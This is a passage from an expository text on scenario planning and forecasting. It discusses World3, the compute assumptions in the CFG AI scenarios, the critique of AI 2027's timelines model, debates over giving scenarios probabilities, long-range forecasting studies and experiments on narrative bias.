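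Other loops hold growth back. As resources run down, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting what is left. In World3 the share is 5 percent while most of the resources remain, 10 percent when half are gone and 50 percent when only 30 percent are left. That leaves too little capital to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls, and farms lose the fertiliser and equipment that industry supplied. The population keeps rising for some time, because the many people born during the years of growth are now having children. It starts to fall when food and medical care run short.

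Delays cause a collapse in World3 where growth might otherwise have levelled off gently. Long-lived pollution takes 20 years to do its harm, so when people first notice the harm, another 20 years' worth is already on the way. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. In another run, people avoided collapse by stabilising population and industry from 1975, but starting the same policies in 2000 was too late. Few people could work out the result of so many loops in their heads, which is the best reason to use a model.

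But the modellers decided which feedback loops to include. World3 treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock and has no prices. Economists objected that scarcity raises prices, which makes people search for new deposits, recycle more and switch to other materials. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* that the collapse disappears if recycling, discovery and pollution control improve by a small percentage each year. The two groups disagreed about how technology progresses. Running World3 a thousand times with different resource figures could not have settled that, because every run would have contained the same loops. Later data can show which runs stayed close to what happened, but a run can match events for the wrong reasons.

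### Six years of compounding

False precision means giving a figure more exactly than the knowledge behind it allows. It is hard to avoid when a model multiplies one guess by another over a projection of several years.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) added numbers to its AI scenarios after it had written the stories. One of them was the amount of computing in each year's largest training run. The Centre put this at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for 2024 and gave each scenario a yearly growth factor. It also gave each a slowdown factor, because electricity, chips and data would become harder to get. Suppose each year's growth factor is the previous year's multiplied by the slowdown factor. In the Take-off scenario, the largest run then grows 3.5 times in the first year, 3.15 times in the second and about 2.8 times in the third. If g is the first year's growth and r the slowdown, total growth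 over six years is g⁶ × r¹⁵:

| Scenario | First year's growth | Slowdown factor | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 times |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 26 times |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 100 times |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 160 times |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 380 times |

If the slowdown factor for Take-off were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the total would be about 850 times. Nobody could have known in 2025 which factor was right. The slowdown matters more than the starting rate because it enters the product 15 times, while the starting rate enters it six times. Raising the first year's growth by a similar proportion, to 3.7, would add only about 40 percent to the total. The small difference between slowdown factors of 0.85 and 0.875 accounts for the whole gap between Diplomacy and Arms Race.

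The Centre describes the slowdown as "a decrease in growth rate", which could also mean that only the part of the yearly factor above 1 shrinks, so that growth of 150 percent is followed by growth of 105 percent. The Plateau total would then be 23 times instead of 1.2 times. The first reading fits the story better, because it puts Plateau's yearly factor below 1 in 2028, and in one of the scenario's two endings nobody trains a new large-scale model that year.

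Checking these assumptions against the Centre's other material takes only a few minutes and reveals two conflicts. One is that the assumptions for Take-off lead to a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, while the Centre's upper bound for that year, taken from the research group Epoch AI, is 10²⁹ for a model trained from scratch. Either growth has to slow sooner or the run has to be described as building on an earlier model, which the bound allows.

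The other conflict is in Plateau. In CFG's *The future of AI*, which contains the stories, the largest public models have used well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. Early in 2027 the leading company starts a run five times larger than any of them, which needs more than 5 × 10²⁷ operations, but the growth assumptions give only about 2.5 × 10²⁷ for that year. The Centre adjusts its trend for some events in the stories, but it doesn't list this run among the adjustments. With a second pass through story and simulation, the writers would have caught this and could have made the run smaller or the growth faster.

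Neither conflict matters much for the Centre's purpose. The Centre advises readers to compare trends across scenarios and not to rely on any single figure, and the ranking from Plateau to Take-off is the same under both readings of the slowdown. The conflicts would matter more to someone planning a power grid around the 2030 figure.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* with a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The story reached a wide audience, and many readers took the simulation as evidence for the story's date. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist writing under a pen name, criticized the simulation's code in detail.

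The simpler of the simulation's two methods starts from an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. The model set this at 15 minutes, with the first doubling to take 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a weight of about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite number:

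4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10 months, and all the rest together take less than 6. After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

As titotal concedes, a curve that breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years. But titotal objected that the team had little evidence for this particular curve and treated the 10 percent as certain, although the result depended heavily on it. To show how weakly the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to the 11 available measurements. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the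 other a horizon of a few months. This repeats the problem with World3, because the choice of curve mattered more than any number the team put into it.

The team's preferred method had a different fault. Its simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by hand, but the write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Readers could easily assume that the simulation used this curve, which was not in the code and gave considerably different dates. A graph that team members had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the simulation either.

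Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, replied the same day. He conceded several mistakes, including the graph, and the team paid titotal a $500 reward. He defended the dates set by hand, because he thinks forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they know things that aren't in the data. He had already released a new version that treated the 10 percent as uncertain. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but still a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027.

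Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project published a longer answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in which it rejected most of the criticisms but admitted "a few outright errors". Addressing all the bugs and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The team then built a new model. It reports that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months of the new model's publication.

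If correcting a model moves its forecast by more than two years, the forecast should not specify a month. The shift doesn't show that 2027 was impossible, and the team never claimed that it was certain. The team had set the story's date before the published simulation and didn't rely on the simulation for it, so the simulation made the date look better supported than it was.

How people should use such a model is harder to settle. The team answers that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's technical case but agrees with the team here. In the comments under titotal's post, Ben West asked which better model people should use for their decisions. Gregory Lewis replied that they should consult many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and give the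 AI 2027 model little weight. That is good advice when the shape of the curve is the main uncertainty, because varying a single model's inputs doesn't change the shape.

### Rules for reporting numbers

The coal region's demographer projected about 239,000 inhabitants in 2060. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows enough to be that precise. Four rules would make this figure, and most numbers in scenarios, less misleading.

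- Give a range. If the population shrinks by between 1 and 2 percent a year instead of exactly 1.5 percent, the region will have between about 200,000 and 280,000 people in 2060. A council can plan schools for that range, and it will not mistake the last three digits of 239,000 for information.
- Show which assumptions matter. The modeller should change the inputs one at a time and report which of them moves the result most, then change the structure as well, for instance by trying another curve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want institutions independent of the AI companies to do this for influential AI models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.
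- Separate inputs from results. The 1.5 percent went into the demographer's model and the 239,000 came out. Readers of AI 2027's timelines model could easily take a date that somebody had chosen for a date that somebody had calculated.
- Label illustrative figures. The ratio of six pensioners to one carer is invented. It was good enough to show that carers could not make up half the workforce, because even a ratio of three to one would give them only about a third of the jobs. To decide how many carers to train, the council would need the real ratio from its own records.

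## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

When the planner presents the coal region's four futures, the council's treasurer will ask how likely each one is. Suppose a retraining programme costs $2 million to prepare now, and having it ready saves $40 million if the power stations close suddenly but nothing otherwise. A council that cares only about average cost should prepare the programme if the chance of a sudden closure is above 5 percent. Councillors who vote for or against the programme are therefore acting as if the chance were above or below 5 percent, even if nobody has mentioned a figure.

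Scenario planners disagree about whether to give the treasurer a number.

### The exchange of 2001

The best-known argument about attaching probabilities concerned the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000. The IPCC called all 40 of them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, had urged the writers to add probabilities, without success, so he took his case to the journal Nature. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), he argued that policy analysts can't judge how serious a scenario's effects are without knowing how likely the scenario is. He warned that if the experts give no estimate, less expert users will have to make their own.

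Two of the scenarios' writers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in Nature two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

The IPCC (2007) later summarised the dispute without taking a side. Schneider's camp wants experts to supply the probabilities because experts, unlike decision-makers, can use established techniques to control known biases. Grübler and Nakicenovic's camp thinks climate change involves deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or do not agree on, the right model, its input values or how its parts interact. Asking them for probabilities might then produce numbers that misrepresent what they know.

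Schneider was soon proved right about the users. In July 2001, other climate researchers who wanted odds for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Giving scenarios equal odds is different from declining to rank them, and it makes the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write. If one team had added ten more coal-heavy variants, the calculated chance of extreme warming would have risen even though nobody had learned anything new.

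Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, accepted that any probability for the distant future is subjective, because nobody can observe 2100. He also showed why such probabilities are hard to estimate. Carbon dioxide emissions equal population times income per person, times energy used per unit of income, times carbon emitted per unit of energy. Because these four factors affect one another (a richer country, for example, can spend more on clean energy), an analyst can't estimate the odds for each one separately and multiply them.

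### Why many planners refuse

Probabilities have to cover every possible outcome, and nobody can list them all. The IPCC's report of 2000 described omissions due to lack of knowledge as "in principle, non-quantifiable". Experts also tend to be too sure of the outcomes they do list. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) gives the example of forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 of American energy use in 2000. Even forecasters who gave fairly wide ranges missed the actual figure. In laboratory studies, people's ranges should have missed the right answer 2 percent of the time but missed it 5 to 50 percent of the time.

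This is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges, but a planner can widen them and reserve some probability, perhaps 20 percent, for futures that nobody has described. That figure is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that such futures have no chance of happening.

Probabilities can also lead readers to focus on the most likely scenarios. If the council hears that its four scenarios have chances of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent, its departments will probably plan only for the first two. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) note in *The Rise of the Futurists* that people often round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American authorities did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

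Ignoring probabilities can be just as dangerous. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

A third objection is that the planner's estimate depends on what people will do, and people react to estimates. If she announces an 80 percent chance that house prices will halve, families will sell and prices will fall sooner. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, describe such behaviour as largely unpredictable.

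How useful probabilities are depends on who is using the scenarios. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change* separates people who have to adapt to climate change from people who decide on emissions. A port manager choosing the height of a sea wall has almost no influence on world emissions, so it helps to know how likely different emission levels are. Governments negotiating emission cuts help determine those levels, so probabilities can mislead them. If they hear that high emissions are unlikely because strict policies are likely, they may conclude that they don't need strict policies, even though the estimate depends on those policies. They need to see what happens without them, however unlikely that is.

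Like the port manager, the coal region's council faces an outcome it does not control. It can therefore use a probability for national carbon policy, but it should not assign one to its own decision about retraining.

### Why it is hard to do without them

Planners who refuse to give probabilities still make judgements about them. They leave out an asteroid strike, for example, because they think it is too unlikely, and they expect readers to accept that everything they included is likely enough to consider. Users then narrow the set further. According to *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, most later studies used only two or three of the IPCC's 40 scenarios.

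Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that scenarios without probabilities often make people more overconfident. Morgan restates the argument in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. People judge a story more probable when it has more detail, an error that psychologists have studied in experiments. The detail also makes it harder for readers to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. A few vivid stories can therefore narrow a council's view of the future when the planner meant to widen it.

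Some evidence suggests that the IPCC's scenarios had this effect on researchers. *How Overconfident are Current Projections of Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide Emissions?* (2007) compared the scenarios with a calculated probability distribution and found that they missed potentially important extremes, so studies that took them as the full range of uncertainty may have been overconfident. But the distribution was also open to dispute. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) reported that there was still no consensus about the probabilities of future emissions.

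Only some decisions require probabilities. Smith and Stern (2011) point out that people can act rationally on climate change without probabilities from climate science. If retraining saved money in all four of the region's futures, the treasurer would not need to know their odds. The odds matter when the best choice differs between futures, and even then a rough figure may be enough. In the treasurer's example, the council only needs to know whether the chance of a sudden closure is above or below 5 percent.

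### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The most damaging misunderstanding of a scenario with no probability attached probably concerns RCP8.5, the highest of the four levels of heating that climate researchers set for their models. They called these levels "representative concentration pathways".

The scenario's designers gave it no probability, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", and readers took it for what would happen without new policies. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the habit to an older method, in which analysts treated a "baseline" as a prediction of the most likely future if governments adopted no new policies.

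In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to almost 5°C of warming, while the policies of the time were expected to lead to about 3°C. They worried that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme warming would make cutting emissions seem harder than it was.

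Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They showed that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed closer to it than to any of the other three pathways. But the pathways differ little in their early years, so a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2080.

Hausfather and Peters have largely won the argument about emissions, since the current climate scenarios no longer include emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Studies that used RCP8.5 can still be useful. For example, a study of what 4°C of warming does to harvests is useful because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than expected. But nobody should present its results as what will happen under present policies.

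Attaching a rough probability in 2010 would probably have prevented much of the confusion, although it would have needed revising as solar power became cheaper. The current scenarios still have no probabilities, but readers are less likely to mistake a name such as "High" for a description of the expected future.

### The odds of a ten-step story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

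0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent.

If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A writer can therefore find every step convincing and still have a story that probably won't come true. Each estimate has to take the earlier steps as given, because coal stations that are unlikely to close in general may be very likely to close once they have lost money for two years.

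Scenario writers can reply that this is true of any detailed story, including the one that eventually happens. Almost every scenario is false in some detail, so its exact probability is of little interest. In a note, the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making compares a scenario with exact figures for every year to a single line through the space of all possible futures. The line has a probability of zero, but a region around it can have a probability above zero. The center calls the line's zero probability the one strictly correct argument against giving the IPCC's scenarios probabilities, and adds that, to its knowledge, the IPCC's team never used it.

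The planner should therefore ask how probable the class of futures is that the story stands for. Suppose the workshop gives loose policy with cheap storage a 10 percent chance, and thinks the power stations would then close suddenly 80 percent of the time. The chance of a sudden closure by this route is 8 percent. The written story also says that a surplus of foreign batteries made storage cheap (half of those cases), that the closure came in 2038 exactly (a quarter of what remains) and that pensioners bought the empty houses (half again). Its chance is

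0.08 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The treasurer needs the 8 percent figure because the retraining programme is worth having whether or not the batteries come from abroad. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the stations could also close suddenly after an accident or a bankruptcy.

Some details lower a scenario's probability more than others. If a few deep causes determine most of the other details, adding those details lowers it only slightly. A vague detail such as "high growth" lowers it less than an exact one because it covers many futures. But a vague term is easy to reinterpret afterwards to fit what happened, so the planner should write down in advance what counts. For example, "sudden" could mean with less than two years' notice.

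### Forecasts over 25 years

All these figures are worthless if nobody can estimate probabilities decades ahead. There is little direct evidence on whether anyone can, because few people record such forecasts and wait to check them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the rare studies. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other highly educated people for forecasts about things that change slowly, and by 2022 the researchers could check the answers.

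The participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 cases in which a border might move or a region might secede. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border conflicts.

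The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows averages over the three periods.

| Question | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' error | Others' error |
|---|---|---|---|
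| New declared nuclear powers | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secessions | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists forecast clearly better than the others. They also beat a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true average, which nobody could have known in advance. They did not do better just by giving high probabilities more often, because when they put the chance above 50 percent they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, though both groups beat the simple rule. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions.

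One explanation is that building a bomb requires visible steps that follow from well-understood physics, while nobody understands as well why borders move. In the coal region, forecasting the age of the power stations' boilers is more like forecasting a bomb, and forecasting national carbon policy is more like forecasting border changes. A planner might trust an engineer's 20-year forecast of the boilers but give less weight to a political scientist's forecast of the policy.

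Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had also chosen questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. The five nuclear changes in the table involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea count in both years and India in one. The study shows that some forecasting skill over 25 years is possible, but not how common it is.

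It also shows how much a score can depend on luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the others put it at 18 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell which estimate was more reasonable.

### How risk adds up over time

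The study also tested whether people understand how a small risk accumulates over time. If an event has a chance f of happening in each of T independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. The same formula applies to Lifland's extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance each month. For a nuclear war with a 1 percent chance each year, it gives a 63.4 percent chance over a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100 percent, and people who average them get 1 percent.

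By the same formula, a 20 percent chance over five years becomes 36 percent over ten and 67 percent over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. The formula works only for steady risks. The coal stations' risk of closing jumps in 2042, when the boilers need an overhaul, so the planner would have to estimate that risk separately for each period.

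### Whether finer numbers help

Words such as "likely" can mislead readers, though even people who accept probabilities may prefer them because 63 percent sounds more exact than anyone's knowledge. In 1961 America's military chiefs privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

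In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how much information forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague terms. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, rounded them to coarser scales and scored them again. With seven equal categories, errors grew by about 2 percent on average. With three, similar to low, medium and high confidence, they grew by 12 percent, and with two by 31 percent. For the top 2 percent of forecasters, using seven categories increased errors by 40 percent on average, although the median increase was 10 percent.

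So precision helps good forecasters, at least over short periods. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the same is true over several years. In a scenario about 2060, the difference between 30 and 33 percent probably means nothing.

Small probabilities are an exception because they add up over time. In the long-range study, forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 percent and had to round anything below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero. If the risk stays the same, a 4 percent chance over five years becomes 18 percent over 25, but a forecaster who rounded the 4 percent to zero would also get zero for the 25 years.

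### Probabilities for some parts only

The planner can attach a probability to some stories and not others, and she can give it as a range. She could tell the treasurer, for example, that a sudden closure has a 6 to 15 percent chance. The whole range is above the 5 percent at which the retraining programme pays for itself, so the council can decide without a better estimate. To avoid a range that is too narrow, she can ask members for their estimates separately before anyone discusses them. Morgan recommends this to the IPCC's author teams because their agreed judgements may be narrower than the same scientists' individual ones. He also suggests listing every development that could make a quantity very high or very low, and having critics revise the list several times, before anyone writes a detailed story.

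She can also give forecasts that apply only within a scenario. For example, she can say "If storage is cheap and the government sets no closing date, there is an 80 percent chance that the stations close before 2040" without predicting what the government will do. Climate scientists do this when they estimate the warming under a given emissions scenario. This separates uncertainty about politics from uncertainty about physics, but a treasurer who has to compare scenarios will still ask how likely the condition is.

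Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, recommend a similar use of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their report, which language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, shows how unstable such forecasts are. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two questions sound similar.

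RAND advises using forecasts to structure scenarios and not planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI in the same way. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how AGI's arrival date would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can infer little about whether a particular decision would make it more or less likely.

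This is sensible advice for choosing which futures to examine, but not for deciding how many resources to give each. An agency that can prepare for only two contingencies out of ten has to choose between them, and it can't do so by their consequences alone. RAND's researchers do accept that some forecasts, such as those based on trends in computing power, are informative.

They also recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, which would cast doubt on scenarios in which AGI arrives late. Planners call such events signposts, and some give probabilities only to these. The coal region's group could estimate the chance that the government sets a closing date by 2030, or that battery prices halve by 2029, without giving odds for its four stories. Anyone can score those forecasts within a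 few years. If the group does badly on them, the council has a reason to widen its ranges for 2060.

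## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

The coal region's group will estimate the chance of a sudden closure after spending hours writing and hearing stories, one of which ends that way. That story may alert them to a danger they had overlooked. It may also cause narrative bias, where people treat a story's coherence as evidence that it is likely. Researchers have tested both effects since the 1970s, mostly in small experiments and often with students.

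### How a plot makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average answer was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion with the suspension. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less.)

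The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 30 percent fall in American consumption a 0.22 percent chance, but gave the same fall together with a steep price rise a 0.36 percent chance.

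In both questions the added event could have caused the other one, and this seems to matter. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the combination. In another version the man over 55 was a different person, so his age could not explain the heart attack, and only 29 percent chose the combination. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as more likely, relative to other crimes, when the words "to prevent him from talking to the police" were added. Scenario writers supply causes and motives deliberately, because a scenario without them is faulty.

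The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have been reminded of a real danger, in which case the lower figure was the mistaken one. Tversky and Kahneman partly allowed for this, as they thought people might overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate those that don't, or both. They also suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because forecasters think of a price rise without being prompted.

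The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues also objected that people may not take the word "probable" in its mathematical sense. But the error also turned up in a bet that did not use the word. Each of 125 students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 percent of the students bet on it.

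Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely even without a plot. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the other group did, though neither group had learned anything about the voters. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and an event they have just pictured comes to mind easily.

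### Experts on Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for the finding that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The book also reports an exception, which arose when Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the main results in *Mind Wide Open* (Econlib, 2006).

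Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts had considered increasingly specific futures, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Each future seemed more likely once they had pictured it, but they did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate.

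The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because it raised their estimates for events that did not happen. According to Caplan, it most misled foxes who specialised in the country concerned. A likely reason is that they knew enough to imagine how each future could come about and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd futures and so made fewer mistakes. This is awkward for planners, who usually try to invite knowledgeable and open-minded people.

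Caplan concludes that scenario consultants are overconfident in their method. The total of 158 percent supports him, because it is wrong whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, since it comes from only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent. If a few more people had voted yes, the experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked right.

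### Whether scenarios make people less sure

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Two early experiments, both described in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), gave opposite results on whether scenarios make forecasters less confident. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares for a strategic question of their own choice. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had psychology students forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students in a control group.

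Phadnis and colleagues point out that only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The experimenters also asked participants for different things. Someone can give a wide range for the population in 2060 and still feel more confident in the middle figure, because they have read a scenario that gives a reason for it.

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reviews two experiments with results similar to Kuhn and Sniezek's. In both, people extended a graph of past figures. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol (1987) gave people an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario, which made them more confident but no more accurate. Önkal and colleagues (2013) found that scenarios also increased confidence when people gave ranges instead of single figures.

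To study practitioners and real decisions, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The participants, invited for their knowledge, included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, they said whether the agency should make particular investments over the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after a session on one scenario, and once more after hearing how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

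The first workshop, at a state transport department, covered 16 investments. In 55 percent of the 343 pairs of first and last answers, the expert had changed the advice or their confidence in it, yet the overall spread of confidence hardly changed. The second workshop, at a seaport, covered 15 investments. Experts changed 69 percent of their 285 judgements, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent because some experts had become more confident and others less, and the changes cancelled out.

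The workshops had no control group, so it is unclear how many experts would have changed their answers just from being asked again. A steady average also doesn't show that the scenarios failed, because the experts may not have been overconfident to begin with. But if scenarios reliably lowered confidence, the average should have fallen in at least one of the workshops.

### What scenarios do to decisions

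The workshops also show how much a single scenario can influence advice. The organisers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, with a similar mix of employers in each group. The experts then divided 100 points among the investments, giving more to those that would be useful in their scenario, and vetoed one to three they thought wasteful.

At the port, experts changed 71 percent of their 404 judgements after the session on a single scenario. Of the changed judgements, 47 percent became more favourable to the investment. That share was 63 percent for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31 percent for those it had found wasteful. An expert's advice about a real investment therefore depended partly on which scenario they received. Some of this link may come from the method, because an expert's own points and vetoes helped determine which investments counted as useful.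 Experts changed only 37 percent of the judgements they had been certain about beforehand.

In the coal region, this would be a reason not to let each department study only the future that concerns it most. If the housing department studied the story of families leaving for a day while the energy department studied the one about solar farms, the two might give different advice for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

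The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans, which is one of the main things planners hope for. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose one of four strategies, ranging from carrying out specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible). After the experts had seen all the scenarios, specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent of answers, and the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 percent.

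This is encouraging, but the questionnaire stated how flexible each strategy was, which may have suggested what the organisers hoped to see. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13. Half the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest this may have been because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that some investments seemed urgent in any future.

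Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are described in another way. For instance, a council might judge a plan more favourably if told that it saves 4,000 of 12,000 jobs than if told that it loses 8,000. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of the decisions themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues note, so the second result may only mean that they found the method convincing.

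### What scenarios do to accuracy

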